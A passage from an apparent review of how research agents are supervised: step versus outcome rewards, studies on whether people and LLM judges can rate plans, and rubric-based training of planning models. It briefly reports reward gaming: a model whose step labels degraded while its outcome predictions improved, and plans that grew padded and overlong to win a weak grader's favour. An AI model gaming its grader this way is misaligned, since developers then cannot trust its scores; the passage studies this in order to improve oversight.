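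Most earlier analyses compared the probabilities of entire runs, so the ratios for individual choices multiply. An agent that is twice as likely as another to make each of ten independent choices is 1,024 times as likely to make all ten. The new bound can use the single-choice ratio of 2 instead of 1,024. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs no more data than process supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. They extend this result to preferences between two runs under the Bradley-Terry model, where the bound also grows exponentially with the range of possible scores.

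The theorem assumes that the total is the exact sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also needs $C$ to be reasonably small, which means the old agent must have tried everything the new one does, and often enough. This condition is hard for a research agent to meet. The totals in the table are informative because runs with different searches go on to the same reading step. In a real research run, the agent's situation is its whole history $h_t$, so two runs that differ at the first search never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing a method that trains language models directly on preferences. If the situation contains all the text so far, covering the steps becomes as hard as covering entire runs, and the amount of data needed can again grow exponentially.

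The theorem also measures data in scored runs, regardless of the effort needed to score them, so a run with one total counts the same as a run with forty step labels. Accounting for effort favours outcome labels in mathematics, because a program can check final answers with almost no effort. For a research report, a rater might need as long to give an accurate total as to label the steps. Under the bound, the amount of data needed can also grow with the cube of the number of steps, so going from 10 steps to 40 could require 64 times as many runs.

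An agent that collects its own data by exploring faces a harder task than one that learns from a fixed set of runs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an exploration problem that is easy with a reward after each step but hard with a reward only at the end.

Developers can also score steps from results by restarting the agent several times after a step and counting how often it succeeds, the hindsight method from the previous section. Jia and colleagues prove that the right reward for a step is its advantage, or how much it changes the expected result. Rewarding the expected result after the step instead can produce a worse agent. Suppose a misread table lowers the chance of a good report from 80% to 70%, while a repair in another run raises it from 20% to 50%. Rewarding the expected result would score the misreading above the repair, even though only the repair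 improved its run's chances.

### Labels every few steps

Raters don't have to choose between labelling every step and labelling none. Emadi analyses labels at every $k$-th step, starting from the idea that later steps gradually blur the effect of an early one. Let $\Delta^2$ measure the initial statistical difference between a good and a bad version of a step, and let $\eta$ be the largest share of that difference that survives each later step. If the next judgement of the work comes $d$ steps later, telling the good version from the bad one takes at least about

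$$n \approx \frac{1}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2}$$

runs. With $\eta = 0.7$ and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, a step that comes 40 steps before the report needs about 16 million rated reports. If someone judges the work ten steps later, the minimum falls to about 350 runs.

Emadi proves that spacing checks evenly is best for the worst-placed step when every step blurs the signal equally. With 1,000 rated runs and the same values, a 40-step run would need at least three intermediate checks, for example after steps 10, 20 and 30. If some stages blur the signal more than others, the checks should be closer together in those stages. In the model, a check evaluates the state of the work at that point, so a rater at step 10 should judge whether the agent has found the relevant trials so far, which reflects all ten steps. Judging only whether the tenth search was sensible would reveal much less about the first nine.

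Repeating the run many times from the same point is a poor substitute for checks, because the repeats tend to share mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 repeats give only about as much information as five independent runs.

These numbers depend heavily on $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the minimum for the early step falls from 16 million reports to about 700, and with 1,000 rated runs the analysis would no longer require intermediate checks. Emadi's experiments used simulated processes and school mathematics, so they don't establish the value of $\eta$ for research. Some research faults may hardly fade, since a trial that the agent never finds is still missing when it writes the report.

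Emadi's result is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem because the coverage ratio $C$ grows exponentially with the length of the run in Emadi's setting. Emadi's limit also applies to a learner that can judge steps only through results. A language model that can already recognize a misread table starts with an advantage.

### Step judgements from outcome labels

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) use this existing knowledge in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, TIPS, a language model is given a finished trajectory, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and predicts whether the final result is correct. Training rewards the whole response if the prediction is right, and nobody checks the step labels. Checking the steps carefully usually leads to better predictions, so the model learns to do it more often.

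They used 3,200 trajectories with outcome labels to train a small model with 4 billion parameters. Its score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. An older model trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues scored 56.5, though it also started from a weaker base model. Written reasoning was essential to the improvement, as a related model gained 13.9 points when it reasoned before labelling but only 0.7 when it gave just the labels.

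However, getting better at finding faults barely helped with choosing correct answers. When the 4-billion-parameter model chose among eight solutions to each problem, it was right 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% afterwards.

The gains were also smaller on trajectories of agents that use tools. There the same model found the first error in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7%. A larger model gained 17.2 points on general assistant tasks but lost 3.2 on questions that combine facts from several documents. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a looser link between steps and outcomes, which they express as a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

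$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ \ge\ H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

$R$ is the model's internal representation of the trajectory before it reasons, and $D$ is whether the result is correct. $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the result at that point, and $H_b(P_e)$ allows for the model's remaining rate of wrong predictions, $P_e$. $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone revealed which steps were correct.

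For example, suppose the uncertainty before reasoning is 0.90 bits and the model predicts wrongly 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. In mathematics, correct steps almost determine the answer, so the last term might be only 0.05 bits, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.38 bits about the steps. An agent, however, can fail because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, even if each step it took was valid. If that raises the last term to 0.50 bits, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the reasoning contains any information about the steps.

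Some models also learn a shortcut. One 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at predicting results, but its step labels improved early on and then got worse. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when prediction accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, which helped in their experiments. Developers could check for the problem directly with a small set of human step labels.

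### What doesn't carry over to research

In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a post about the work of Lightman and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that it didn't know how far the results would extend beyond mathematics. One obstacle is that both founding experiments depended on known answers. Uesato and colleagues gave the raters who labeled the steps a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer. Both teams then used final answers to measure whether the labels had helped. An open research question often has no known answer to show the rater or to test the trained model against.

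Research also often allows several reasonable next steps. After searching the journals, the migraine agent could search a trial register, follow up the references in a review, or write to an investigator. Two competent raters who would have chosen differently may give the same step different labels. A reward model trained on these labels partly learns the raters' habits, and may give a low score to a sound but unusual approach.

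Raters also have trouble judging a step that seemed sensible beforehand but turned out not to help. Uesato and colleagues told raters to mark a step that was incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the solution. A register search that returns nothing fits neither description, so raters can't use this rule to decide whether it was worthwhile. Both teams also treated the first mistake as the end of the useful solution, which makes sense for a calculation. But a research agent can repair its plan during the run, and a rater who stopped at the first mistake would never credit the repair.

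Finally, step labels can miss a step that the agent left out. Suppose the migraine agent never searches the registers but does its other four steps competently, and each scores 0.95. The product of the scores is 0.81, well above the 0.49 of the run that searched the registers and then had trouble with a table. To catch the omission, a rater has to check the whole plan for missing steps.

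## Can raters recognise a good plan before it is carried out?

Asking raters to check a plan for missing steps helps only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one. Two 2025 studies tested this ability by collecting opinions of plans, having people carry out the plans, and comparing the opinions with the results. One used short plans for answering quiz questions, and the other used proposals for research projects that took about 100 hours each. In both, the opinions predicted the results poorly.

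### Choosing a plan, then following one

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built an interface called Planorama, in which 126 people answered questions using written plans. Half of the 300 questions were school maths word problems, and half were trivia questions that required several facts. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans, usually of about three steps. The plans listed what to work out or look up but gave no answers. For example, the first step in a plan for "where was the first tsar born?" might be to find out who the first tsar was.

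Most participants first saw both plans and chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. They then received one of the two plans at random and followed it one step at a time. They had three minutes and could use a calculator or a Wikipedia search. The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions, with about seven to nine executions per plan.

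Nobody could try both plans for a question, because the first attempt would give away the answer. A plan could therefore seem helpful only because stronger problem solvers happened to receive it. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the skill of each candidate and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The probability that person $j$ answers correctly with question and plan $i$ is

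$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of that question with that plan, and $\gamma_i$ is how sharply success depends on skill. The same difficulty, rescaled, also enters a formula for how long a correct answer takes. The two plans in a pair share a question, so the plan with the lower difficulty is the more helpful one.

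Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, plan A has difficulty 0.5, and plan B has difficulty −0.5. If A goes to people with skill 1, 62% of them succeed. If B goes to people with skill −1, only 38% succeed. A has the higher raw average, but a person of average skill (0) would succeed 38% of the time with A and 62% with B. The model can detect this because it also uses the same people's results on other questions. The correction mattered little, as simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

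### How often the preferred plan was the better one

The plan most people preferred was also the one that helped people more in 52.0% of the mathematics pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs. Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 150 pairs of each kind it could easily score from 42% to 58%. Balepur and colleagues also gave the plans to an agent built on GPT-4o and checked which plan helped it more. They then tested whether GPT-4o as a judge, or any of six reward models, could pick the helpful plans.

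| What picked the plan | Picked the plan that helped people: maths | Trivia | Picked the plan that helped the agent: maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |
| The agent's own results | 57.3% | 62.7% | – | – |

The reward models did worse than chance at picking plans for the agent.

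Participants' preferences matched the GPT-4o judge's in 67% of the mathematics pairs and 69% of the trivia pairs, so they weren't choosing at random. They seem to share an idea of what a good plan looks like, but that idea has little to do with which plan works. They also didn't know which plan suited them personally, since they were about as accurate and as fast with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen.

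Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the results. Suppose that one plan leads 80% of people to the right answer and the other leads 60%. With nine people following each plan, the better one comes out ahead about 82% of the time (splitting ties evenly), so even a perfect judge would score only 82%. On the same assumption, the participants' score of about 54% would mean they recognised the better plan 56% of the time. Noise therefore can't explain their low score, unless the two plans in most pairs were nearly equal.

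The two plans in each pair may not really have differed, since Balepur and colleagues had checked all the plans for quality. The better plan in each pair did produce clearly better results, but sorting plans by their results guarantees some difference. The plan that helped people also helped the agent in 62.7% of the trivia pairs. Chance would not easily produce that much agreement, so this is stronger evidence of a real difference. The evidence is weaker in mathematics.

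### What makes a plan look good

People preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and in mathematics they preferred plans with a less varied vocabulary, perhaps because "find x, find y" looks orderly. Five such surface features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences. They explained more of the variation in the models' preferences, 37% in mathematics and 58% in trivia. In trivia, unlike people, the models preferred plans with more steps. But the same features explained almost none of the variation in how helpful the plans were, except in trivia, where they explained about 5% and shorter plans did help people.

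A preference for short plans could do more harm in research. For the migraine question, a three-step plan to find the major trials, read them and summarise the results is easier to like than a six-step plan that also covers trial registers and changed outcomes. But the shorter plan would miss the unpublished gabapentin trial.

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 pairs in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that were hard to see without trying the plans. For example, one trivia question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Most people preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but the search tool returned an irrelevant page. Everyone who followed the rejected plan, which used two smaller searches, got the right answer.

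Others preferred attractive wording or a familiar method. In one pair of plans for a mathematics problem, every participant chose the neatly structured plan, which led to a wrong answer. The other plan was correct but ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result. Another question gave a basketball player's total points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged. Most people chose the plan that used the season's totals and divided at the end, the order they probably learned at school. Only 30% of those who followed that plan got the right answer, while everyone who divided first and worked with the smaller per-game numbers did.

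Both basketball plans are mathematically valid, but one is easier to get wrong. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent to follow the 25 least helpful plans. Most failed because of a mistake in carrying out a valid step. For example, one person had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven.

These are execution faults by the test from the first section, since perfect execution would have removed them. But a plan can also be poor because it asks for steps that its executor tends to get wrong, so a rater has to know what the agent is bad at. A rater who can easily read a results table may approve a plan that requires the agent to read forty of them, even though the agent misreads one in ten.

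The study's findings have limited relevance to research plans because the participants were students and volunteers rather than specialists, and they judged short plans for questions with known answers. Long research plans give raters more to misjudge, but they can also contain more serious faults that a specialist would notice at once, such as leaving out the trial registers.

### Research proposals before and after the work

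Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested specialists' opinions of real research proposals in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). The proposals came from their earlier study, which the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes. In that study, experts in natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds and studies language models) wrote ideas for new ways of prompting a model, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others on the same seven topics. The study involved 104 researchers and 49 proposals per condition. The team gave all the proposals a uniform style before blinded reviewers rated them. The reviewers found the AI's proposals more novel, with no significant difference in feasibility.

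For the new study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out one proposal each, with 19 written by people and 24 by the AI. Participants named the topics they preferred, and the team assigned each a random proposal from those topics, so nobody could pick the most promising one. Neither the participants nor the later reviewers knew whether a person or the AI had written a proposal. Each participant worked for 103 hours on average and submitted code and a short paper. A new group of 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed as follows.

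| | People's ideas, before → after | AI's ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI's ideas | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 | 0.001 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 | 0.004 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the scores of both kinds of idea really fell by the same amount. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on every measure, so reviewers had overrated those ideas compared with people's.

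It is less clear whether the AI's ideas were actually worse. If all 181 reviews are treated as independent, people's ideas scored significantly higher after execution on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and the overall score (p = 0.01 for each), though not on novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, because a weak project lowers all of its scores. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each project and compared the 43 averages, no difference was significant, with p-values from 0.175 to 0.586. Comparing how far scores fell is more sensitive because it measures each idea against its own earlier score, which removes much of the variation between ideas.

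On three of the four measures, the average score for people's ideas hardly changed, but this doesn't show that reviewers could tell which ideas would succeed. Within each group, an idea's score before the work was usually only weakly correlated with its score afterwards. For excitement, the correlation among the AI's ideas was moderately negative, so the ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards.

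### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

The executors had not simply carried out the AI's ideas badly. Si and colleagues let them change experimental details, such as the datasets or models tested, but not the proposed method. Executors made 2.9 changes per human idea and 3.1 per AI idea. Those working on AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on average, but reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their work almost equally faithful to the proposals.

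One kind of change that did matter was the switch from human to automatic evaluation, which the executors made in six of the AI's proposals to save money and time. These proposals had called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to evaluate the results. For one of them, the human evaluation was a major reason for its high excitement score beforehand, and reviewers criticised its absence afterwards. Even without these six proposals, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly further than those of people's.

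Most of the gap probably arises because reviewers considered different things before and after the ideas were carried out. Beforehand, they often assumed the method would succeed. One wrote that an idea would be worth publishing if its experiments showed significant improvements. Afterwards, almost all considered how well the method had performed, and they paid more attention to unsuitable measures, missing comparisons with earlier methods, missing tests of which component mattered, and high computing costs.

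A reviewer can see some of these faults, such as a missing comparison with earlier methods or a high expected cost, before anyone runs the proposal. But usually only the results show whether the method works, so better reviewing could close only part of the gap.

The study covers only 43 projects, all about prompting, and a single AI system from 2024. Its rule against changing the method also made the test stricter than normal research. Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project started with. A proposal with a weak method can still lead to a good project if the researcher or agent revises it after the first results.

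More recent models may also produce different plans. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI systems' proposals with papers published in 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals trailed most in expected success, where AI proposals had previously scored higher than human ones, and least in presentation. However, the human work had already made it to publication, which makes it a harder standard than fresh proposals. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, so the experts' predictions remain untested.

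### Would more expertise help?

Li and Chen note that the expert reviewers in Si and colleagues' earlier study agreed on only 56.1% of rankings, compared with 66.0% and 71.9% for reviewers of complete papers at two machine-learning conferences.

Experts do better with a narrower question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked 12 machine-learning researchers whether the experiments in a proposal could properly test its hypothesis. They used a language model to extract proposals from papers submitted to a conference, leaving out the results. They compared the researchers' verdicts on 327 proposals with the soundness scores that reviewers had given the full papers.

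The detailed figures that Ho and colleagues report imply that the two verdicts matched for 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, is about 0.53. Most of the disagreements went the same way:

| Reviewers of the full paper | Researcher called the proposal sound | Researcher called it unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound (119) | 69 | 50 |
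| Unsound (208) | 17 | 191 |

Researchers who saw only the plan approved 8% of the proposals that the reviewers considered unsound, but rejected 42% of those that the reviewers considered sound. The researchers may have been too strict, the extracted proposals may have lacked details that the full papers provided, or good results may have made the reviewers more generous about the methods.

The 80% is probably an overestimate of how well experts judge ordinary plans. Ho and colleagues removed the hardest cases by excluding papers with middling soundness scores and papers whose reviewers disagreed. Scientists also write up their experiments after seeing the results, so a plan taken from a finished paper may be tidier than the original. A sound experiment can still show that an idea doesn't work, which may be why experts could agree about soundness but failed to predict which proposals would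 succeed.

This suggests asking specialists whether a research agent's plan could answer the question, rather than whether they expect it to produce a good report. A specialist doesn't need to guess what trial registers contain to see that a search limited to journals can't settle whether gabapentin prevents migraines.

Averaging more opinions helps less when raters share a bias. The preferences in Planorama were already majority choices, and a larger group of raters would still have favoured short and familiar plans.

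### Can a language model do the judging?

Specialists are expensive, so developers often use LLM judges, which are language models that grade work in place of people. Ho and colleagues tested 12 models on the same 327 proposals. On average, the models approved 91% of the proposals that the researchers had called sound, but also 65% of those they had called unsound. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved 15% of the unsound proposals but only 33% of the sound ones.

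GPT-5.4 did best with the ordinary instructions, rejecting 73% of the unsound proposals and approving 70% of the sound ones. Under the strict instructions it rejected everything. It was much better at detecting gross faults than subtle ones. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. An LLM judge of this kind could screen out plans that make no sense, but a specialist would still need to judge the rest.

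Access to the literature doesn't necessarily help. Li and Chen gave a judge two later versions of each of 26 early research ideas. One described what the scientists went on to do, without the results, and the other was a language model's rewrite, produced in one attempt. The judge preferred the scientists' version on novelty by 19 pairs to 3 (the rest were inconsistent), but preferred the rewrite on feasibility by 16 to 8. Overall, it favoured the untested rewrite in 10 of the 26 pairs.

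When Li and Chen let a judge search for earlier work before assessing novelty, the scientists' lead over the rewrites shrank to 13 pairs against 9. The search found work similar to the scientists' specific claims, but some of the rewrites' claims were too vague to match anything, and the judge let them pass. Li and Chen recommend treating a claim that the search can't match as unsupported. Nobody carried out the rewrites, so some of the judge's preferences may have been right. But a judge that lets vague claims pass would also reward a research agent for vague plans.

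### What a rubric could ask

Grading a plan against a rubric, or list of criteria, isn't enough to make the verdict accurate. Si and colleagues' reviewers scored novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness separately, and their verdicts were still inaccurate. *IdeaScientist* (2026) also warns that LLM judges, which often grade ideas by rubric, can reward style.

A more useful rubric might direct raters to the visible faults that reviewers tended to miss. For a machine learning proposal, raters could check which earlier methods the experiments compare against, whether the measures are the usual ones, and whether the budget covers every step. For the migraine plan, they could check where evidence against the drug would appear and whether the agent would look there. Raters could also ask a question suggested by Planorama, namely which step the agent is most likely to get wrong and how that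 mistake would affect the answer.

These questions would at least direct raters' attention away from a plan's length and wording. Whether they would improve predictions is unknown, because neither Si and colleagues nor Balepur and colleagues compared ratings made with and without such a rubric. A later section covers how developers train agents on plans graded by rubric.

### Trying a small part of the plan first

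A rater doesn't have to predict a result that a quick test can show. In Planorama, one search would have shown that the preferred plan for the Auckland Aces question didn't work. An agent researching migraine treatments could spend a few minutes searching a trial register for one drug, and the rater could see whether the search finds trials that aren't in the journals.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) shows how cheap such trials have become in machine learning. Six models from 2026 read seven recent NLP papers and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. For each experiment, the models set a threshold for success and estimated the chance of reaching it. They also ranked the experiments in each set by how worthwhile they seemed. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, with a limit of 45 minutes on one GPU per experiment. When one agent worked alone, a set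 of five cost about $15, or $3 per experiment. By comparison, Si and colleagues paid reviewers $50 per review and executors about $2,700 per project.

The models' forecasts were more accurate than assuming that every experiment had the same chance of passing, with an average squared error of 0.192 compared with 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions did about equally well, so the agent's own reading and searching had not measurably improved its predictions.

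The rankings were less useful. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the one that model auditors later valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the agent had listed first when writing its proposals worked about as well. Both the agents and the models that judged their proposals tended to rank this experiment at the top. The judges also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, much as people in Planorama preferred familiar methods. Models did all the ranking and also assessed which experiments were valuable, so these results don't show how well a human specialist would choose.

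Raters need to see more than whether an experiment passed. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still produced informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis, while a fifth of those that passed were inconclusive. In one case, four agents tested the same idea and all four results supported it. The three that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, and the one that required 8 failed.

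A trial can also fail because it was carried out badly. *IdeaScientist* points out that the result of a trial depends on both the quality of the idea and the skill of the person or system implementing it. In Kanke's study, the auditors judged 18% of one model's experiments to be unsound, compared with 3% of the other's. Someone who rejects a plan after a failed trial should therefore check whether the agent carried out the trial properly.

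Agents can use trial results well when the goal is clear. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), 24 human experts and 20 models designed a series of experiments for eight machine-learning tasks, while a separate agent ran each experiment and reported its result. The best model needed 2.3 times less computing time than the best human expert on each task to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The study doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing results, because nobody had to design all the experiments in advance. It does show that the weaknesses of AI proposals from 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do on tasks with quick, measurable results.

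Neither study tested whether seeing the results of a small pilot makes human raters better at choosing between plans. To find out, researchers could show some raters only the plans and others the plans with pilot results, then carry out every plan in full. Such a test would be affordable for literature searches and small computing experiments. For a clinical trial or months of laboratory work, even the pilot may be expensive, and a cheap one may be a poor guide to the final result. Raters would still have to judge such plans mainly by whether the design could answer the question.

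## How are judgements of plans used in training?

Experts are often wrong about which plan will succeed, but they do better at narrower questions, such as whether the proposed experiments could test the hypothesis. Developers can turn narrow questions into a rubric, grade an agent's plans against it and train the agent to earn higher grades. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) did this for research plans. The training used rubrics from published papers and no human ratings. Experts compared the plans only at the end.

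### Turning papers into goals and rubrics

It would take experts a long time to write thousands of research questions and decide how to grade plans for each. Finished papers already record what the researchers wanted, what constrained them and what they learned. Goel and colleagues had a language model process each paper in four steps:

1. It described up to three insights that the researchers had used to solve their problem.
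2. For each insight, it wrote a research goal, describing the situation the researchers faced when they needed the insight.
3. It wrote 15 rubric items for each goal. Each had to name something that a valid plan must contain, and none could demand a specific result that nobody could predict.
4. It summarised the paper's own solution as a reference plan.

A second model cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best goal from each paper. This gave 6,872 training goals in machine learning. The team built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects.

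One of the goals is to improve the documentation that language models follow when using software tools. Half of the rubric items for this goal repeat its stated requirements, such as full automation. The other half cover things not stated in the goal, such as deciding when to stop revising the documentation.

These rubrics bring hindsight into a judgement that the grader makes before anyone carries out the plan. If a review of migraine drugs had found the unpublished gabapentin trial, a rubric drawn from it would probably include a search of trial registers. A rubric drawn from a review that searched only journals would probably leave it out, and training would then do nothing to correct that fault. Rubrics can also turn one team's choice into a requirement. One item for the documentation goal calls for trial and error modelled on how people learn to use tools, so a sound plan that took another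 approach would lose a point. (Developers can also draw rubrics from raters' written reasons, which a later section covers.)

### How the grade changes the model

The model being trained receives only the research goal. A frozen copy of it from before training grades its plans using the rubric and the reference plan. Checking a plan against a rubric is easier than thinking of everything in the rubric, so a model can give itself useful grades.

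For each rubric item, the grader finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines. That part must cover the whole item, give specific details, contain no overlooked flaw, justify its choices, avoid needless cost, raise no ethical problem and fit the rest of the plan. A single violation fails the item. The reward is then

$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \text{penalty}$$

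The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or lacks its start and end markers, and 0 otherwise. Without a length limit, plans grew much longer during training, because a longer plan touches on more items and LLM judges tend to favour length.

The model writes eight plans for each goal, and training compares each plan's reward $r_i$ with those of the other plans in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

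Training makes plans with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose four of the eight plans satisfy six out of ten items and the other four plans satisfy four items. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the better plans get +1 and the worse ones −1. Adding 0.2 to every score would not change these values, so uniform leniency is harmless. But a grader that gives higher scores for a particular feature, such as technical detail, will push the model towards that feature.

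Goel and colleagues tested the parts of this method on a model with 4 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 judged what share of the rubric items the model's plans satisfied.

| How they trained the model | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Rewards from the rubric items only | 19.8% |
| Rewards from the general guidelines only | 20.9% |
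| Rewards from both | 29.7% |

Training the model to imitate the reference plans made it worse. The model copied their style, down to the same first word, and began to miss requirements stated in the goal. The reference plans were vague summaries that themselves satisfied only 24.1% of the items, so this result doesn't show that imitating good plans would fail.

### What the experts thought of the plans

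For the main test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from a 30-billion-parameter model before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. On average, they rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 for usefulness to a graduate student, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

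The trained model's plans won 77% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 73% on soundness. They won only 44% on how clear they were to execute and 36% on feasibility, because training had made the plans more complicated.

Nobody carried out any of the plans. In 73% of comparisons, experts expected the trained model's plan to lead to better results, but Si and colleagues found this kind of forecast unreliable.

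The experts also disagreed a lot about individual goals. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, whatever the goal, all three would prefer it for about 34 of the 100 goals and all three would reject it for about 3. The actual numbers were 31 and 2. The experts therefore showed little agreement about which goals the trained model had handled better, beyond a general preference for its plans, though tied scores may have lowered both counts. The study is good evidence that experts prefer the trained model's plans on average, but it gives only weak evidence about any single plan.

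Experts rated the rubric items highly, giving them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for quality and judging 84% of them at least necessary for a good plan. In a typical rubric of ten items, a good plan could therefore do without one or two.

Experts who graded plans against the rubrics usually passed an item if the plan addressed it at all. They passed 80% of items for the trained model and 74% for the untrained one. Three LLM judges were much stricter. They failed 89% to 98% of the items that the experts failed, but passed only 22% to 49% of the items that the experts passed. A rubric item such as "searches trial registers" therefore needs to specify whether a passing mention is enough or the plan must name the registers and search terms.

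### When the grader stops being a good guide

The frozen grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 had cut down the rubrics and chosen the training goals, but its scores didn't count towards the reward. The plans were filling up with unnecessary detail, which the weaker grader seems to have wrongly rewarded. The weaker grader's scores for cost-efficiency also rose, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the trained model from step 100.

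A stronger model can catch this kind of drift, but its judgements may also differ from people's. Claude Sonnet 4's overall preferences between plans matched the experts' majority choice only 50% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. GPT-5's matched 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Developers who use an LLM judge to decide when to stop training should first compare its judgements with a sample from experts.

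Outside machine learning, the study relies only on LLM judges. Using rubrics, they scored the trained models' plans 12% to 22% higher in relative terms. Direct comparisons were less consistent. For medical goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model's plan in 69% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 61%, but Claude Sonnet 4 in only 29%. It is therefore uncertain whether this training would improve a plan for the migraine question.

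### Rewarding the plan that shows up in the run

Grading a written plan misses any changes the agent makes to it while working. A developer can instead reward good planning across the whole trajectory, if a reward model or LLM judge can recognise it. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these evaluators can do so with Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same request and tools, and the evaluator picks the better one. The pairs cover complex planning, recovery from tool errors, tasks that the available tools can't help with, and requests the agent should refuse.

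Seventy percent of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models. The rest are altered versions, in which the agent might ignore a changed budget or repeat a failed search without fixing it. Some alterations change only the agent's text, not its tool calls, so the evaluator can't spot the worse run by its length or format.

Wang and colleagues had three LLM judges score each trajectory from 1 to 5 and took the median. Trajectories on which the judges disagreed widely went through another review, and the team dropped any that stayed unclear. They then paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones, and kept a pair only if an LLM judge comparing the two directly also preferred the high-scoring one.

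As a final check, two people independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.86 on refusals and 0.71 on complex planning. If each side of a pair was equally likely to be the better one, 0.71 means they disagreed on about one planning pair in seven. These figures measure how well the annotators agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the LLM judges' labels.

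The evaluators were right about 70% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows four of the 21 evaluators that Wang and colleagues tested. In multi-turn tasks, the user sends further messages during the run. The average covers all seven groups of pairs in the benchmark.

| Evaluator | Single-turn planning, hard | Multi-turn planning, hard | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
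| Qwen-Plus (LLM judge) | 74.7% | 68.8% | 55.9% | 70.0% |
| INF-ORM 70B (reward model) | 74.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5 (LLM judge) | 62.2% | 45.8% | 84.8% | 68.5% |
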